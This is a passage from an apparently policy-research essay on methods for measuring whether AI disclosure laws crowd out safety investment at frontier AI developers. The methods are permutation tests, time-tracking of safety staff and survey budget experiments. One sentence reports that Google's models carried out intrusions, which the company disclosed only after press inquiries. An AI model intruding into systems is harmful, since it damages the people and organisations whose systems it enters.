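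A national law could end these comparisons by covering every leading developer on the same day. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require the largest developers to publish information about how they train their models, and says the industry wants one national rule instead of several state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz criticises a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. If Congress acts soon, researchers will have little time to find out how SB 53 affected safety investment.

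### The problem of small numbers

With so few developers, chance could explain even a large difference between them. If a law covers three of six developers and has no effect, the covered three could just as well have been any other three. There are 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 ways to choose three developers from six. A permutation test calculates the difference between the chosen three and the remaining three for each of these 20 choices. The p-value is the fraction of choices that give a difference at least as extreme as the observed one.

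For example, safety staff might grow by 5%, 10% and 15% at the three covered developers and by 20%, 25% and 30% at the other three. Of the 20 possible groups of three companies, the covered group has the lowest average growth, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. That is the smallest p-value possible with three of six companies covered, however large the displacement. If safety staff at the third covered developer had grown by 22% instead of 15%, one other group would have a lower average, and the p-value would be 0.10.

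| Developers covered | Possible choices | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 5 of 6 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 6 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 of 10 | 252 | 0.004 |

Researchers commonly treat a p-value of 0.05 or lower as significant, and the lowest that a test with six developers can produce is 0.05. If the test allowed for the law either raising or lowering investment, the lowest would be 0.10. Monthly figures would not solve the problem, because they add observations without adding companies.

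Including ten developers would make the statistics much better, but the added companies would probably be smaller and less like the leaders. The test also assumes that every set of companies was equally likely to be covered, whereas the law covers the largest by design.

### Early preparation, incidents and share offerings

If companies prepare for a law before it takes effect, studies can underestimate its effect. A developer might have 100 safety staff when a governor signs a law, 120 when the law takes effect three months later and 125 after another year. A study that measures from the date the law took effect would find an increase of 5, while one that measures from the signing would find 25. Researchers should take their baseline from before companies expected the law to pass, and could use news coverage and lobbying records to judge when that was.

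The incidents of 2026 happened at companies that the disclosure laws cover. Google disclosed its models' intrusions only after the Wall Street Journal inquired about them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If these companies spent more on security in 2026, the cause could be the incidents, pressure from the press, the laws or all three.

Anthropic's most recent changes could distort the results of a study of New York's law, which takes effect in January. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The same day, it announced the staff moves that Mathur describes. A study that compared December with the following months would begin when Anthropic had unusually many people working on safety and was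 doing unusually little training. Once training resumed, safety's share of computing power would probably fall, and researchers could wrongly attribute the drop to the law.

Mathur reports that Amodei denied that any incident prompted the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. A chief executive who believes this might move staff to safety whether or not a law required disclosure, and comparing legal dates would not reveal why.

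Anthropic's share offering in the same quarter could also have changed its spending. OpenAI is preparing an offering too, according to The Indian Express. If OpenAI lists much later than Anthropic, researchers could check whether safety staffing changes around each offering, though evidence from two companies would be weak.

### Recording how safety teams spend their time

Time records avoid some of these problems because they show what researchers stopped doing in order to write a report. Chan and colleagues propose software that tracks how AI researchers divide their time. They want to find out how automation changes research, but the same software could measure displacement:

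1. Before a new duty starts, the developer and an outside evaluator agree on categories of work. These should separate legal reports, tests that only the law requires, tests that the team already ran, long-term research and product work.
2. The software records several months of ordinary work.
3. It keeps recording while the team prepares its first reports and for at least six months afterwards, to show whether researchers make up the lost time.
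4. The evaluator checks a sample of the records against calendars, code and computing logs.

The records would help estimate the two unknown fractions in the budget formula: f, the share of the compliance bill paid from the safety budget, and w, the share of the work the developer would have done anyway. California's law has been in force too long to allow a clean baseline, but developers could still begin keeping them before the Illinois audits start in 2028.

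A developer could improve the study by randomly choosing which qualified researchers work on a report. There are about 138 billion ways to choose 20 researchers from 40, so the number of possible assignments would no longer limit the statistics. The result would apply only to that developer, and it would understate the loss of research if the other 20 interrupted their own work to help.

Staff may object to being tracked, and Chan and colleagues list privacy as a problem for companies to manage. A manager who wanted the law to look harmless could tell staff to record legal work as research, and one who opposed the law could tell them to record research as legal work. Human hours will become a less complete measure as AI agents do more of the research, so the records should include the agents' computing time.

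Outside evaluators have had this kind of access before. Anthropic let METR see sensitive internal data and interview its researchers for a study of how quickly the company was improving its models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the published report, and one of its founders accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. A displacement study might need fewer redactions, because it could publish the hours without saying what the research was about.

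### Asking people to divide a budget

Beliefs and political support are easier to test, because researchers can decide who reads about a law:

1. Recruit a sample of voters, and a separate sample of legislators, their staff and other officials.
2. Randomly assign each person to read either a short, accurate description of a disclosure law or an unrelated text of the same length.
3. Ask everyone to divide $100 million between alignment and control research, security, data centres and an unrelated programme such as road safety.
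4. Ask whether they would vote for a minimum safety standard, and how dangerous they think AI is.

If the displacement claim is right, people who read about the law will give less to alignment, control and security. Unlike rating scales, a fixed budget forces them to make a trade-off, as the carbon tax experiments did. If they give less and also think AI is safer, the likely reason is overconfidence. If they still think AI is just as dangerous, they may feel that the government has already done its part.

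Another group could read the same description with an added sentence saying that the law sets no minimum level of safety. If that sentence brought the allocations back up, politicians could prevent some displacement by describing the law accurately.

Each group needs about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, where σ is the standard deviation of the allocations and δ is the difference between the group means. If σ is $20 million, detecting a difference of $2 million takes about 1,570 people per group, and detecting a difference of $5 million takes about 250. Officials are harder to recruit, and with 100 in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about $8 million or more.

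Participants in such an experiment don't lose real money, and they read one page rather than follow the news for a year. Real officials also have to consider their party, donors and other demands on the budget. The experiment could show that a disclosure law changes what people want to fund, but not that it changed what a government funded.

### Which designs to try first

| Design | Rank by feasibility | Rank by what it could settle | What it could settle |
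|---|---|---|---|
| Survey experiment | 1 | 3 | Whether learning about a disclosure law changes support for research funding and safety floors |
| Time records | 2 | 1 | How much research time reporting takes, and whether staff make it up later |
| Staggered start dates | 3 | 2 | Whether states with disclosure laws later pass fewer safety floors or fund less research; for companies, only very large effects |
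| Legal thresholds | 4 | 4 | How the duties on large developers affect companies near $500 million in revenue |

A survey experiment is the easiest option because it needs no developer's permission and could be finished within months. Time records require developers' cooperation, but they could be the most informative because they measure the lost research directly. They would not show the loss of a research team that managers decided not to create because of a disclosure law. Only comparisons between companies could detect that loss, and with so few developers, it would have to be very large to show up.
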